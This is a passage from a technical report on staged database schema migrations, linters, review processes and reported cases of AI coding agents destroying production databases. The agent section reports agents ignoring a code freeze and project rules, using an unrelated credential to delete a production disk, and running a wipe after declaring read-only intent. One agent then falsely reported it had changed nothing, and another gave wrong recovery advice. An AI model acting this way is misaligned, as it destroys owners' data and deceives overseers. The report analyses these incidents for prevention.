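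Its recipe for changing a column's type is riskier still. It adds a second column, copies all values in one UPDATE, drops the original and gives the new column the old name. The recipe is printed as one block of SQL, which makes it essentially the five-line script. Pasting it into a migration would replace one Critical finding with several that pg-migration-lint rates as Minor or Info.

Linters also do little to check whether a migration can be properly undone. Django Safe Migrations reports data migrations that have no reverse script, but accepts a "no-op", a reverse script that does nothing. Django can then mark the migration as undone without changing the data. The rule therefore tests only whether a reverse script exists, and a team still has to check what that script would restore. pg-migration-lint recognises down migrations by their file names and lowers every finding in them to Info,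 because they aren't expected to follow the same safety rules. But down migrations can destroy data too, as the one for step 1 does.

The rules are still useful. The warning about the rename is correct, and an engineer who didn't know that old copies of the program would fail learns something important from it. But the recipe needs to be checked as carefully as the original migration.

### False alarms and overrides

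Even a perfect migration of "posts" produces findings. Before version D starts, the team has to remove the NOT NULL constraint on "published", and Squawk has a rule against that. In step 6 the team drops the column, which triggers ban-drop-column however long the team has waited. Both findings are reasonable because the commands deserve a second look, but the team has to override them to finish.

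Other alarms are wrong. In February 2026, Squawk's developers added a warning about foreign keys in newly created tables and withdrew it five days later, because a new table has no rows to check. The linter ddlcheck rates adding a mandatory column with a default as high severity because, according to *Add Column Check*, PostgreSQL must update every row. PostgreSQL hasn't needed to do that for constant defaults since version 11, and pg-migration-lint recommends the same command as a fix.

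Engineers can override a finding with a comment. In Squawk, "squawk-ignore" followed by a rule's name turns off that rule for one statement, while "squawk-ignore-file" with no name turns off every rule for the whole file. pg-migration-lint and Atlas have similar comments. Naming one rule for one statement is better, because a file-wide override also hides problems added later. Squawk 2.54.0 doesn't report overrides that no longer suppress anything, so a comment copied from an old migration can stay unnoticed until it hides a real finding.

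A squawk-ignore comment doesn't have to include a reason. From "squawk-ignore ban-drop-column" alone, a reviewer can't tell whether the engineer checked every server or just wanted the warning to go away. An agent can write the comment as easily as it writes the migration. A team could require the author to state which release stopped using the column and who confirmed that the release was fully deployed, which would at least give the reviewer something to verify.

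People also filter findings when there are too many. CodeRabbit, an automated code-review service, runs Squawk on proposed migrations. CodeRabbit's *Squawk* says the service leaves two rules out of its review comments to reduce "low-signal findings", even if a team has configured Squawk itself. One is the rule on time limits. There is a case for omitting it, because many teams set the limits in their migration tool, where Squawk can't detect them. But for a team that hasn't set them, the missing limit is the main danger in step 1.

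CodeRabbit also suppresses syntax errors. Since version 2.41.0, Squawk reports no other findings for a file in which it detects a syntax error. So a migration that Squawk can't parse appears to get no comments from it, and a reviewer could easily mistake the lack of comments for approval. The migration might still run in PostgreSQL, since Squawk's developers regularly fix cases in which it failed to parse valid SQL.

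### How much do linters help?

The Squawk README and pg-migration-lint's rule reference explain what the rules detect but give no figures for outages prevented. A good measurement would compare incidents before and after a team adopted a linter and count how often engineers overrode a finding that turned out to be right.

A linter might have prevented one of the three GitLab incidents described in the first section. That incident involved a mandatory column without a default, the pattern that Squawk's adding-required-field rule targets. Even then, the usual fix would have helped only if GitLab had waited for the deployment to end before making the column mandatory. In another incident, a trigger overwrote correct values with wrong ones, and none of the rules described here examines what a trigger does to the data. The third came from a change in the format of background jobs and involved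 no migration. Three incidents are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that a team should expect a linter to catch known bad commands and look elsewhere for mistakes in timing and meaning.

The same limit applies to using a linter to judge migrations written by language models. A model that had learned to satisfy the rules could produce the three files above, which would score well on a count of findings even though they would turn 10 million posts into drafts.

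## How do organisations divide one change among releases and reviewers?

No linter can confirm that every server has stopped using "published", so organisations rely on people and on waiting between releases. GitLab makes developers spread the removal of a column over three monthly releases. Two database specialists approve the migration, and a release manager decides when to run it. GitLab also publishes its rules, its incident records and much of the debate behind them, so outsiders can see why each rule exists.

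### Three releases for one dropped column

GitLab's developers use Ruby on Rails, which reads each table's list of columns when a server starts, keeps the list in memory and builds queries from it. If a server starts on Monday and the team drops the "published" column on Tuesday, the server may still include "published" in its queries, even if programmers have removed every mention of it from their code. Those queries fail until the server reloads the list, which may require a restart.

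Developers therefore have to tell Rails to leave the column out of its list. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* has a one-line rule for this. With "posts" in place of GitLab's own table, it looks like this:

```ruby
class Post < ApplicationRecord
  ignore_column :published, remove_with: '12.7', remove_after: '2019-12-22'
end
```

The full removal then goes as follows:

| Release | Change | What the separate release prevents |
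|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | ignore "published" and remove all code that uses it | servers still have the column in memory when it disappears |
| 12.6 | drop "published" | the team loses the column before it knows that 12.5 works without it |
| 12.7 | remove the ignore rule | servers running 12.6 put the column back in memory just before the drop |

Release 12.6 still needs the ignore rule because GitLab drops the "published" column only after that release is running everywhere. Every copy of 12.6 therefore starts while the column still exists. Without the rule, those copies would add the column to their lists and fail as soon as it was gone. Copies of 12.7, the third release, start after the drop, so they don't need the rule.

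The rule includes a date because work on 12.7 began on December 18, four days before the release of 12.6. GitLab.com, the company's own site, receives new code several times a day, so a developer who removed the rule on December 19 might have deployed that change there before the drop had run.

A day or two between steps would probably be enough for GitLab.com alone, but many organisations run GitLab on their own servers and install a month of changes in one upgrade. Steps that reached GitLab.com a week apart would reach these customers together. For the same reason, GitLab takes two releases to drop a table and four to convert an ID column to a larger number type.

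### A rule that grew out of failures

GitLab used to allow less time. In GitLab's *Remove ignore_column :data from Event*, developers planned to drop a column in version 10.0 and remove its ignore rule in 10.1. For version 12.1, they removed a set of ignore rules, put them back, and removed them again. GitLab's *[12-1-stable-ee] Fix no-downtime upgrades* then restored the rules in that version because customers needed them to upgrade without downtime.

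Until late 2019, GitLab developers put the ignore rule and the column drop in the same merge request (a proposed change to the code). After a production incident, GitLab's *Improve tooling and documentation to safely drop database columns* (2019) proposed splitting the change across three releases. It also proposed giving each ignore rule a removal date and automatically checking for rules past that date.

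On January 6, 2025, visitors to GitLab.com got errors for 16 minutes, and background jobs were affected for another 14. GitLab's *2025-01-06* (2025) traces the errors to a migration. As a corrective action, GitLab's *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs* expanded the explanation of why developers must ignore columns before dropping them. This correction suggests the migration removed a column that running servers still had in memory, more than five years after GitLab had proposed a procedure to prevent such errors.

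### What the reviewers check

GitLab's *Database Review Guidelines* require a database reviewer, and then a database maintainer, to approve any migration. An automated job runs the migration and its down migration, and the reviewer must read the output of both. Another job runs the migration on a copy of the database and reports how long it took.

When a change drops a column, the reviewer must also make sure that an earlier release ignored it, which they can check in the earlier merge request. For example, GitLab's *Ignore columns* merge request only adds ignore rules, and it links to a separate request that removes the columns.

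GitLab also has an AI reviewer for database changes. It reads the merge request and the test output and posts a single advisory note. It can't run tests or measure queries itself, and the two human approvals are still required.

GitLab's *Migration Style Guide* states that every migration "must be reversible", but developers mainly use down migrations on their own machines, for example when they switch between branches. When something goes wrong on GitLab.com, engineers roll forward, and GitLab advises other organisations to restore the backup they made before upgrading. In one exception, after a migration removed old columns from the table of builds, GitLab gave administrators a command to run its down migration in production as a workaround for an error.

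The automated check tests whether a down migration restores the database's structure, but not whether it restores the data. GitLab's sample down migration for a dropped column therefore passes, even though the column it adds back is empty. If a migration changes data irreversibly, GitLab accepts a down method that does nothing, provided that a comment explains why.

For data migrations, GitLab requires the merge request to explain how the team could recover the data after an incident, what users would notice if the migration went wrong, and roughly how many records it changes or deletes. A recovery plan is far better evidence that a change can be undone than a down migration that runs without an error. But for dropped columns, GitLab asks for the earlier ignore rule instead. That rule shows that the program no longer needs "published", but not that anyone has saved the old values, so a reviewer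 would have to think to ask about them.

### Who starts the drop

GitLab puts the drop in a post-deployment migration, which runs after the new program has reached every server. Until 2022, these migrations ran at the end of each deployment. According to GitLab's *Decide on the future of post-deployment migrations*, once such a migration had run, the team couldn't roll back the program, even if the fault had nothing to do with the database. A rollback took about an hour, but preparing and deploying a fix could take six. One engineer estimated that at least one deployment a day included a post-deployment migration.

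GitLab moved these migrations into a separate run in July 2022, according to its *Announcement* (2022). GitLab's *Deployments* describes the current process. A release manager starts the run by hand, usually between 06:00 and 09:00 UTC, when few people are using the site. The migrations run first on a staging copy of the site and go to production only if automated tests pass there.

Release managers aim to run migrations once a day, but they skip the run during incidents, around the monthly release, and whenever they want to be able to roll back. The author of a migration therefore doesn't choose when it runs, and anyone at the company can delay it by declaring a serious incident.

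GitLab tightened this further in 2026. Its *Decouple the post-deploy migration execution from patch releases* calls post-deploy migrations a "point of no return" and bars them from security fixes, which the company deploys to a deadline. To make an exception, a member of one of three authorised groups has to add a label to the merge request. A script then posts a permanent note of the approval. If anyone else adds the label, the script removes it and blocks the change.

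The ban affects few security fixes, since only 16 of about 1,274 past ones contained a post-deployment migration. In one of those 16, the migration was itself the fix, so GitLab needs the exception.

GitLab treats every post-deployment migration as a barrier to rollback, even one that only builds an index. In GitLab's *Question, post deploy migrations as blockers identification*, an engineer had rolled back past one because its down method did nothing, and asked whether that was a mistake. The safety of a rollback depends on whether the older program can work with the current data. An empty down method doesn't show that it can, because GitLab also uses empty down methods for changes that lose information. GitLab's long-term plan was to classify these migrations by what they do, so that dropping a column would block a rollback but building an index wouldn't.

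### Separate scripts at OpenStack

OpenStack's developers write cloud software that other organisations install, so they can't schedule the destructive step. Instead, they separate it in the code. Bayer's *Online Schema Migrations* proposed splitting each migration in Neutron, OpenStack's networking component, into two scripts that operators run separately: an expand script that only adds to the schema and a contract script that only removes from it.

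Bayer splits an existing migration as an example. The original creates a table, copies rows into it from older tables, and drops several columns from one of those tables. In the split version, the expand script creates the table and the contract script drops the columns. Neither script copies the rows, because Bayer expected the running program to move the data in future.

Each contract script can name the expand scripts it depends on, and the migration tool then runs those first. The tool guarantees only this order. It doesn't check whether an old server is still running or whether the data has been copied, so an operator who ran Bayer's two example scripts one after the other would lose the old values.

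Keystone, OpenStack's identity service, uses the same division. OpenStack's *Database Migrations*, with notes on changes up to version 24, describes one branch of expand scripts and one of contract scripts. Developers must split any migration that both adds and removes things. Expand scripts may insert data and add tables, columns, indexes and triggers, but may not modify or remove existing data.

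Keystone also requires that both releases can read whatever either one writes, with triggers keeping the two structures in agreement. If a trigger can't keep them in agreement, it should block the write. On "posts", the trigger would reject any attempt to make a post members-only while the old program is still running. This is safer than leaving the option out of the authors' menu, because it also stops a forgotten script from storing the value.

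These rules are less clear about where the backfill belongs. The sensible reading puts it in the expand branch, where Keystone allows data migrations to fill new columns. A strict reader could still object that a backfill modifies existing data, which expand scripts may not do.

Sorting commands by whether they add or remove something can put them in the wrong phase. Two constraints on "posts" show this:

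| Command | Phase in Bayer's proposal | When it has to run |
|---|---|---|
| let "published" be empty | contract, because it removes a constraint | before version D starts |
| make "status" mandatory | expand, because it adds a constraint | after version A has gone and the backfill has finished |

GitLab times constraint changes so that the running program can tolerate them. Its developers remove a NOT NULL constraint before deploying the new program and add one afterwards.

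The column lists that Rails keeps in memory can also cause errors when a team adds a column. GitLab's *2021-07-15* (2021) describes queries that combined two lists of members, one using the columns Rails had in memory and the other naming its columns explicitly. After a migration added a column, only the second list included it. Users saw errors because the database can't combine lists with different numbers of columns.

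### A second person's approval at PlanetScale

PlanetScale's customers change a live schema by opening a deploy request, where the reviewer sees how the proposed schema differs from the current one. PlanetScale also runs its own checks and warns about possible data loss. A team can require an administrator's approval. Administrators then can't approve their own requests unless the organisation has only one administrator.

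For step 6, the reviewer would see "published" in red. If the author had put steps 1 and 6 into one request, the reviewer would see "status" in green and "published" in red, and might reasonably take the change for a simple replacement. The schema difference doesn't show that nobody has filled "status", or that half the servers still run version A. A reviewer helps only if they know to ask about these things, though GitLab's reviewers at least have a specific fact to look up.

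| | What the reviewer sees | Evidence due before the destructive step | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | output of the migration and its down migration, and a trial run on a copy | an earlier release ignored the column, and tests pass on staging | a release manager |
| Keystone | separate expand and contract scripts | every copy of the program runs the new version | whoever upgrades the installation |
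| PlanetScale | the schema difference, with warnings | an administrator's approval, if the team requires one | whoever deploys the request |

### What splitting costs

If GitLab's rules applied to the blog, the change to "posts" would probably take five monthly releases:

| Release | Program | Database change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | add "status" before deployment, run the backfill afterwards |
| 2 | C | none, once the team has checked the backfill |
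| 3 | D, ignoring "published" | let "published" be empty, before deployment |
| 4 | D, ignoring "published" | drop "published", after deployment |
| 5 | D, without the ignore rule | none |

That is four months from the first release to the last, for work that Hodgson thinks a practised team could do in an hour or two. Nearly all of the extra time is spent waiting. Missing one monthly release adds another month.

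More steps also mean more approvals. Releases 1, 3 and 4 change the database, so each needs its own reviewer and maintainer. GitLab has few people who can do this work, and usually asks authors to get a first approval of their program code before requesting a database review. A reviewer who sees only the fourth release may struggle to judge a drop that was prepared for months earlier, so each merge request should link to the previous ones.

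Release managers also take on some of the extra work. GitLab considered collecting post-deployment migrations and running them once a week, which would have left rollback available on most days. But other teams would have had to wait for their migrations, and a large batch would have been riskier to run than a small one. GitLab chose more frequent runs, even though they meant more work for release managers.

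The sequence also needs temporary code, such as ignore rules and dual writes, and somebody has to remove it at the right time. Version 12.1 shows what happens if they remove it too early. If they never remove it, the code piles up. GitLab's dates help because a developer can find every expired rule and delete them together. Becker, a GitLab developer, did this for a group of columns the company had dropped in version 16.8.

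Teams can easily leave a contraction unfinished because the last steps give users nothing new. If the blog stopped at version C, every save would write both columns forever, and authors would never get the members-only option. If it stopped at D, the "published" column would stay in the table with increasingly wrong values. An analyst who counted posts by that column would get a plausible but false number, whereas the same query would fail if the column had been dropped. Neither case loses data, so an unfinished contraction is much less harmful than a premature one.

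Long sequences can also leave installations with different schemas. GitLab has been converting its ID columns to a larger number type so that they don't run out of numbers. New installations have the larger type everywhere, but older installations, including GitLab.com, still have columns on GitLab's list to convert. Until that list is empty, developers have to write code that works with both types.

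### Is it excessive for a small system?

People often object that a small team doesn't need all these steps, and GitLab and OpenStack do both offer shorter routes. On a small table, GitLab's developers can rename a column within one release, using a trigger to keep the old and new columns in sync. Only the removal of the ignore rule has to wait for the next release. According to GitLab's *Post Deployment Migrations*, all migrations run together by default, which requires downtime, and administrators have to change a setting to postpone the post-deployment ones. OpenStack's Keystone also supports upgrades with downtime.

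GitLab argues against the downtime option by pointing out that it once let developers mark migrations as requiring downtime, and in four years nobody did. But hundreds of thousands of organisations run GitLab's software, so its developers have far more reason to avoid downtime than the owner of a blog with one server.

GitLab makes another exception that is more useful to small teams. When developers change the permitted format of certain stored data that only GitLab.com uses, they wait for each deployment to finish rather than for a monthly release. The monthly wait exists because GitLab can't see its customers' servers. A team that runs all its own servers can check them directly. It can take the same steps in order without spending four months on them, because it can start the next step as soon as the last old copy of the application has stopped.

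Downtime removes the need for dual writes, but it doesn't make dropping the old column any safer. On a blog with one server and 50 posts, the owner could save a copy of the column first, or leave the drop until the following week, with almost no extra effort.

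## How have AI agents destroyed databases, and would staged steps have prevented it?

In five widely reported cases from 2025 and 2026, AI agents deleted or emptied live databases. None of the accounts describes the destructive command as a step in a planned migration. The agents were working around an error, cleaning up or checking something when they ran a command that deletes or resets data. A rule about splitting migrations into steps would have prevented little of this damage unless the agents had also been unable to run commands outside those steps.

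Most accounts come from the owner of the data or from a company with something to sell. Several also rely on the explanation the agent gave when asked. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates the explanation after the event and it can be plausible but wrong.

### Agents that broke instructions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the AI agent from Replit, a platform for writing and hosting programs. Fortune reported that the agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production systems. Fortune didn't name the command the agent ran or the credential it used.

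Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, but why it did so is much less certain. The agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. That explanation deserves no more trust than the agent's advice about recovery. It told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, and he then recovered the data manually.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the car-rental software company lost its database on April 24, 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging copy of the system when a credential didn't match. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single request, "volumeDelete", to the hosting company Railway. Railway deleted the disk that held the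 production database, along with the backups stored on it.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete disks. The project's rules prohibited guessing, and they prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the second rule, read literally, didn't cover databases. In its "confession", the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The only evidence for that guess is the agent's text, but Railway confirms both the token and the request.

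PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent a Saturday without records of who was coming to collect a car. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS later got all its data back. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to PocketOS.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token was effectively all-powerful, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that the request took effect at once. Someone who deleted a disk through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API couldn't be undone. Railway's staff knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a forum thread about a disk deleted on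 April 13, an employee explains that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

### A cleanup with an old state file

The loss at DataTalks.Club, a site with courses on data engineering, began with a sensible staged plan. The site's owner, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. In February 2026 he was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud, AWS. He planned to copy the existing site there, move its domain records, put the new version on a subdomain, and switch the main domain only when everything worked.

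Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it has created in a state file. He had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform began to build everything a second time. He noticed, stopped it, and told the agent Claude Code to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent worked, he copied the old Terraform folder across so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it and replaced the new state file with the old one. It then wrote that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. With the old state file in place, that command deleted the course platform's database, network and servers. AWS deleted the automatic snapshots too.

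The agent had access to all of this because the two sites shared one Terraform setup. It had advised Grigorev to keep them separate, but he declined, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He also saw the agent's message about `terraform destroy` and let the command run because it sounded logical. AWS support found a snapshot he couldn't see from his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The platform held two and a half years of coursework, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the mistake in setting up the laptop, which matches Grigorev's account.

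### Reset and force commands

Many database tools have commands for developers who want to start over. Prisma's `migrate reset` wipes a database. Its `db push` changes a database to match the schema in the program's code and can delete whatever no longer fits. Both are useful on a laptop with test data.

Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, that the tools' error messages lead agents to the dangerous option. When a warning stops an automated run, the message includes instructions for bypassing it, such as "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". An agent trying to make a command succeed is likely to add the flag.

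Madden's example is issue 36183 in Claude Code's public bug tracker. Someone asked the agent to change one schema field, and it dropped 87 tables. The credential came from the project's .env file, a text file of settings, which pointed at the production database. Madden doesn't give the exact command or the agent's instructions, or say whether anyone recovered the data. Prisma was also announcing a new version without these commands, so this is the weakest of the five accounts.

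Earlier versions of Prisma offered to reset the database when the live schema no longer matched the migration history. In *Data lost*, qavaeat describes running the development command `migrate dev` and attributes the loss of a company's orders and payments to such a reset. Prisma stopped offering these resets in version 6.5. In August 2025, Prisma (2025) announced that version 6.15 would recognise popular coding agents and require explicit confirmation before one of them ran `migrate reset`. This check helps only if the agent uses a command it covers.

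### Was the shadow database to blame?

Prisma's `migrate diff` command compares two versions of a schema, but running it can empty a database. To work out what schema a set of migration files produces, Prisma runs them all in a shadow database, a disposable second database that it empties first. Prisma usually creates this database itself, but hosted services often don't allow that. The developer then has to supply an address, and Prisma will empty whatever database is at that address.

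```sh
npx prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations \
  --to-url "$PROD" --shadow-database-url "$PROD"
```

This command names the production database twice, as the database to inspect and as the one to empty. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, an agent running Claude Opus 5 made this mistake on July 28, 2026, while repairing the schema of a personal project on the hosting service Supabase. The developer had given it access to production. Prisma dropped all 22 tables, and the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that backups saved only part of the data. Neither account mentions an instruction that should have stopped the agent.

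The entry relies on the developer's report on Reddit, and no one has independently confirmed the cause. But the explanation is very likely right, because the same command emptied another company's database, where the evidence is much better. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published earlier that July, describes an investigation at a company that makes blogging software. PostgreSQL's internal records showed that the tables were new, which ruled out a mass deletion of rows. Tables that Prisma didn't manage had survived.

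The investigators then found the command above in the agent's saved session, timestamped 14:32:39. The first new user account appeared in the empty database 72 seconds later. The agent had taken the production address from a .env file left over from an old debugging session.

Just before running the command, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that production was healthy and that it had changed nothing. A rule requiring approval for every step the agent considered destructive would not have stopped this command.

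People also make this mistake without an AI agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's forum, azarapersi describes accidentally running the command with the production address. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, yousefnijim describes finding 37 rebuilt tables after the same error. *Production Data Loss* (yura250292, 2026) and *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (bushmasterhtps) also report it.

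### A planned migration that destroyed data

In at least one case, the destructive command was part of a reviewed migration. SAM, a bot that manages coding agents, publishes a journal about its own code. One of its agents needed to add two columns to the "projects" table. It wrote a migration that built a replacement table, copied the rows, dropped the original and renamed the copy.

Seven other tables referred to "projects" under a rule that deletes their rows when their project is deleted. Dropping the original "projects" table emptied all seven without an error. The migration had switched foreign keys off first, but this had no effect on the hosted database, and the journal contains only guesses about why. Five AI reviewers had examined the change, and one had written a section on migration safety, but no review covered which other tables depended on "projects".

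Two commands to add the columns would have been enough, without dropping anything. This is the expand step on its own, and a rule requiring it would have prevented the loss. A linter would have prevented it too, and SAM now has a script of about 200 lines that reads all the migrations, maps the dependencies between tables, and blocks dangerous drops. The hosting company's point-in-time recovery restored the data to its state two minutes before the migration.

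### The cases compared

| Case | Destructive act | Would a migration linter have seen it? | Would separate approval have stopped it? | Was there an independent backup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | deletion, command not reported | unknown | only if Replit had enforced it, since a freeze was already in force | data was recoverable, source not reported |
| 87 tables | probably a reset or synchronise command | probably not | probably, if the tool had enforced it | not reported |
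| DataTalks.Club | delete command for infrastructure | no | doubtful, since the owner saw it and let it run | only a snapshot that AWS could reach |
| PocketOS | delete request to the host | no | only if Railway had enforced it | three months old, and Railway recovered the rest |
| Supabase project | comparison command that reset the database | no | not if the agent decided which steps were destructive | partial |
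| SAM | planned migration | yes, with a rule about dependent tables | five AI reviewers missed it | yes |

In at least three of the first five cases, the destructive command wasn't in a migration file, so a linter had nothing to check. Requiring approval might have helped more, but that depends on what the approver is shown. Grigorev could have refused to run `terraform destroy`, but the agent gave him a one-line reason why it was tidier when he needed a list of what it would remove.

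### Does a rule about plans help?

Suppose the blog's owner tells an agent to change "posts" in the six steps described earlier, and to ask before dropping "published". The agent plans the steps correctly, but the backfill fails at step 3, and the agent tries to clear the error with `db push --accept-data-loss`. If the schema in the code no longer contains "published", the command drops the column three steps before the agent was supposed to ask for approval.

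The five cases fit this pattern well. Grigorev's plan was staged, and the damage came from a cleanup that wasn't in it. Lemkin and Crane had instructions in place that their agents could ignore. So a rule about how an agent writes its plans can't guarantee anything while the agent can act outside the plan.

Such a rule may help even if the agent is able to break it, because agents may follow written rules most of the time. Post-mortems rarely cover the databases that survived. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. But Cyera sells security products, and we can't calculate a failure rate from its count without knowing how many tasks went well.

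SAM's migration shows that confining the agent isn't enough either. Replit now has a milder form of the same problem. According to Replit, its agent can no longer modify the production database. But when the user publishes the program, Replit applies the agent's structural changes to production, including deleted columns and tables. If an agent replaced "published" with "status" in the development database, the owner could drop the live column by publishing. A staged plan would help a great deal, because the agent's changes can reach production only through publishing.

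Limiting access would probably have prevented more of these losses than any rule about plans. If its .env file had contained no production address, Wisp's agent could have run the same command without harming the production database. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev also says that access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command. He now reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and tests every day that one of them can be restored.

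Later reports from 2026 concern files but show the same weakness. In TechRadar's *I broke something*, a developer told an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, which is close to the expand step. The test folder contained links to the live files, and the agent's cleanup followed them and deleted 48,218 originals. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the safeguard correctly identified the home directory as dangerous to delete, but the cleanup then deleted it because the script used one variable name for both the test and the cleanup. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server.

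### The agent's conduct or the tool's design

The strongest case for blaming the agent is PocketOS. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it searched outside its task for a credential and used it on a disk it hadn't identified. Better tools would have limited the damage, but a careful engineer with the same token would have stopped and asked. The Replit agent can also be faulted for acting during a freeze and then giving its user wrong advice about recovery.

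Madden prefers to call these losses "tool failures". That is convincing for the shadow database, because the people on Railway's forum made the same mistake. A command for comparing schemas shouldn't be able to erase a live database because somebody typed an address in the wrong place. The argument is weaker for `terraform destroy`, because that command is meant to destroy infrastructure.

Everyone in this dispute except Grigorev has a reason to blame someone else. Prisma was promoting its redesign, Railway was defending its service, and Crane had angry customers and had contacted lawyers. Grigorev calls the loss his own fault, and he's at least partly right, since he overruled one warning and approved the last command. Others blame owners in general. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, guitarfire described losing a Supabase database. Another user replied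 that the real bug was giving an AI so much access.

A team that blames the agent will look for a better model or write stricter instructions. That may not help, since Crane was already paying for what he considered the best model available. Changes to the tools also protect against human carelessness. Railway's 48-hour delay gives a customer time to recover a deleted disk whether an agent, a script or a tired engineer sent the request.

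## How could an agent be required to work in reversible steps?

A migration tool can already enforce part of this. Prisma 8, which Madden presented in July 2026, labels the operations in a migration by the kind of change they make and checks the database before and after each one. It also removes the reset command and the comparison that needed a shadow database, both of which emptied databases in the cases above. But Prisma 8 doesn't make an agent wait between expanding and contracting, and its checks apply only while the agent uses Prisma.

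Madden says that Prisma 8 is now the default version on npm, the standard installer for JavaScript packages, but Prisma's documentation index still lists it as a release candidate.

### What Prisma 8 checks

A programmer who uses Prisma writes a file listing the tables and columns the program needs. Prisma calls this file a "contract", which has nothing to do with the contract phase, so "schema declaration" is a clearer term. When the programmer edits the declaration, Prisma compares it with an earlier version and writes a migration, without connecting to a database.

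Prisma's *How migrations work* defines four classes of operation:

| Class | Definition | Example on "posts" |
|---|---|---|
| additive | adds something new | add "status" |
| widening | changes a structure without losing rows or values | let "published" be empty |
| data | changes rows, not structure | the backfill |
| destructive | can lose rows or values | drop "published" |

Most operations also carry two checks. For step 1, the precheck confirms that "posts" has no "status" column, and the postcheck confirms that it has one of the right type. Prisma applies the operation like this:

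1. Run the postcheck. If it passes, the change is already there, so skip the operation.
2. Otherwise run the precheck, and stop if it fails.
3. Run the SQL.
4. Run the postcheck again, and stop if it fails.

Running the postcheck first makes a migration safe to repeat. After the last operation, Prisma compares the whole database with the schema declaration. On PostgreSQL, the run is one transaction, so a failed check at any point leaves the database unchanged.

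The database also stores the version of the declaration it matches, and each migration records its starting and ending versions. If the stored version doesn't appear in the migration history, Prisma won't start. According to Prisma's *Applying a migration*, Prisma also won't run a migration whose files no longer match a stored hash, a short fingerprint of their contents. This catches SQL that an agent edits by hand after a review. If the agent edits the source file and recompiles it, the migration gets a new, valid hash, so the team still has to compare the migration with the version it reviewed.

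### What an agent can still do

Prisma's `db update` command changes a development database directly, but it doesn't stop anyone from giving it a production address. In July, an agent could accept the destructive operations in the current plan with the `-y` flag. Prisma's *db update* now describes a narrower rule, under which the agent must name each item that may be lost, for example with `--delete Post.published`. An unattended run fails without these approvals.

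A flag that names the column is better than one that accepts any loss, because a reviewer can see the name in the command. But the error message lists the flags to add, which is what Madden criticised in older tools. Prisma's prompt for coding agents includes `--delete Post.published` in the command that plans the drop, so an agent that follows it confirms the deletion before seeing the error. Once the migration exists, `db migrate` applies it with no further confirmation.

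The version check is weaker than Madden suggests. A wrong address in the .env file leads to the refusal he describes only if that database's version is outside the project's history. Staging and production normally share one history, so if an agent meant to migrate staging but had production's address, Prisma would find production's version in the history and apply whatever was pending there. According to Prisma's page on recovery, a column changed by hand doesn't stop a migration from starting either, because the stored version stays the same. A later check may still stop the migration.

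The classes can also miss changes that destroy data. Prisma's *Editing a migration* tells programmers to set the class themselves when they write raw SQL, so an agent could label `DROP TABLE comments` as additive and nobody would see a warning. The data class covers both filling an empty column and wiping a full one. `UPDATE posts SET published = NULL` counts as data because it changes rows but not the structure, so it runs without consent, which Prisma requires only for destructive operations.

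The same guide includes an example that would pass every check but break running programs. It replaces a true/false column, "isAdmin", with a text column, "role", which is nearly the same as the change to "posts". One migration adds "role", fills it, makes it mandatory and drops "isAdmin", all in one transaction. Every old copy of the program would fail as soon as the transaction committed. The guide also offers a version with two migrations, but as a way to avoid keeping some extra files.

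The postcheck for the example's backfill looks only for users with no role. If the programmer had swapped the two values, every ordinary user would have become an administrator and the postcheck would still have passed.

An agent can also bypass Prisma. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the production password from opening its own connection, and that Prisma can only report the difference afterwards. Older versions require confirmation from agents they recognise, and Prisma (2026) extended this requirement to `db push --accept-data-loss`, but an agent that Prisma doesn't recognise gets no confirmation prompt.

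### Branches, runners and review gates

Other products restrict what the agent can reach. A database branch is a separate copy of a database that an agent can change without touching the live one. Several hosting companies offer branches, including Neon, which publishes instruction files for agents on how to use them.

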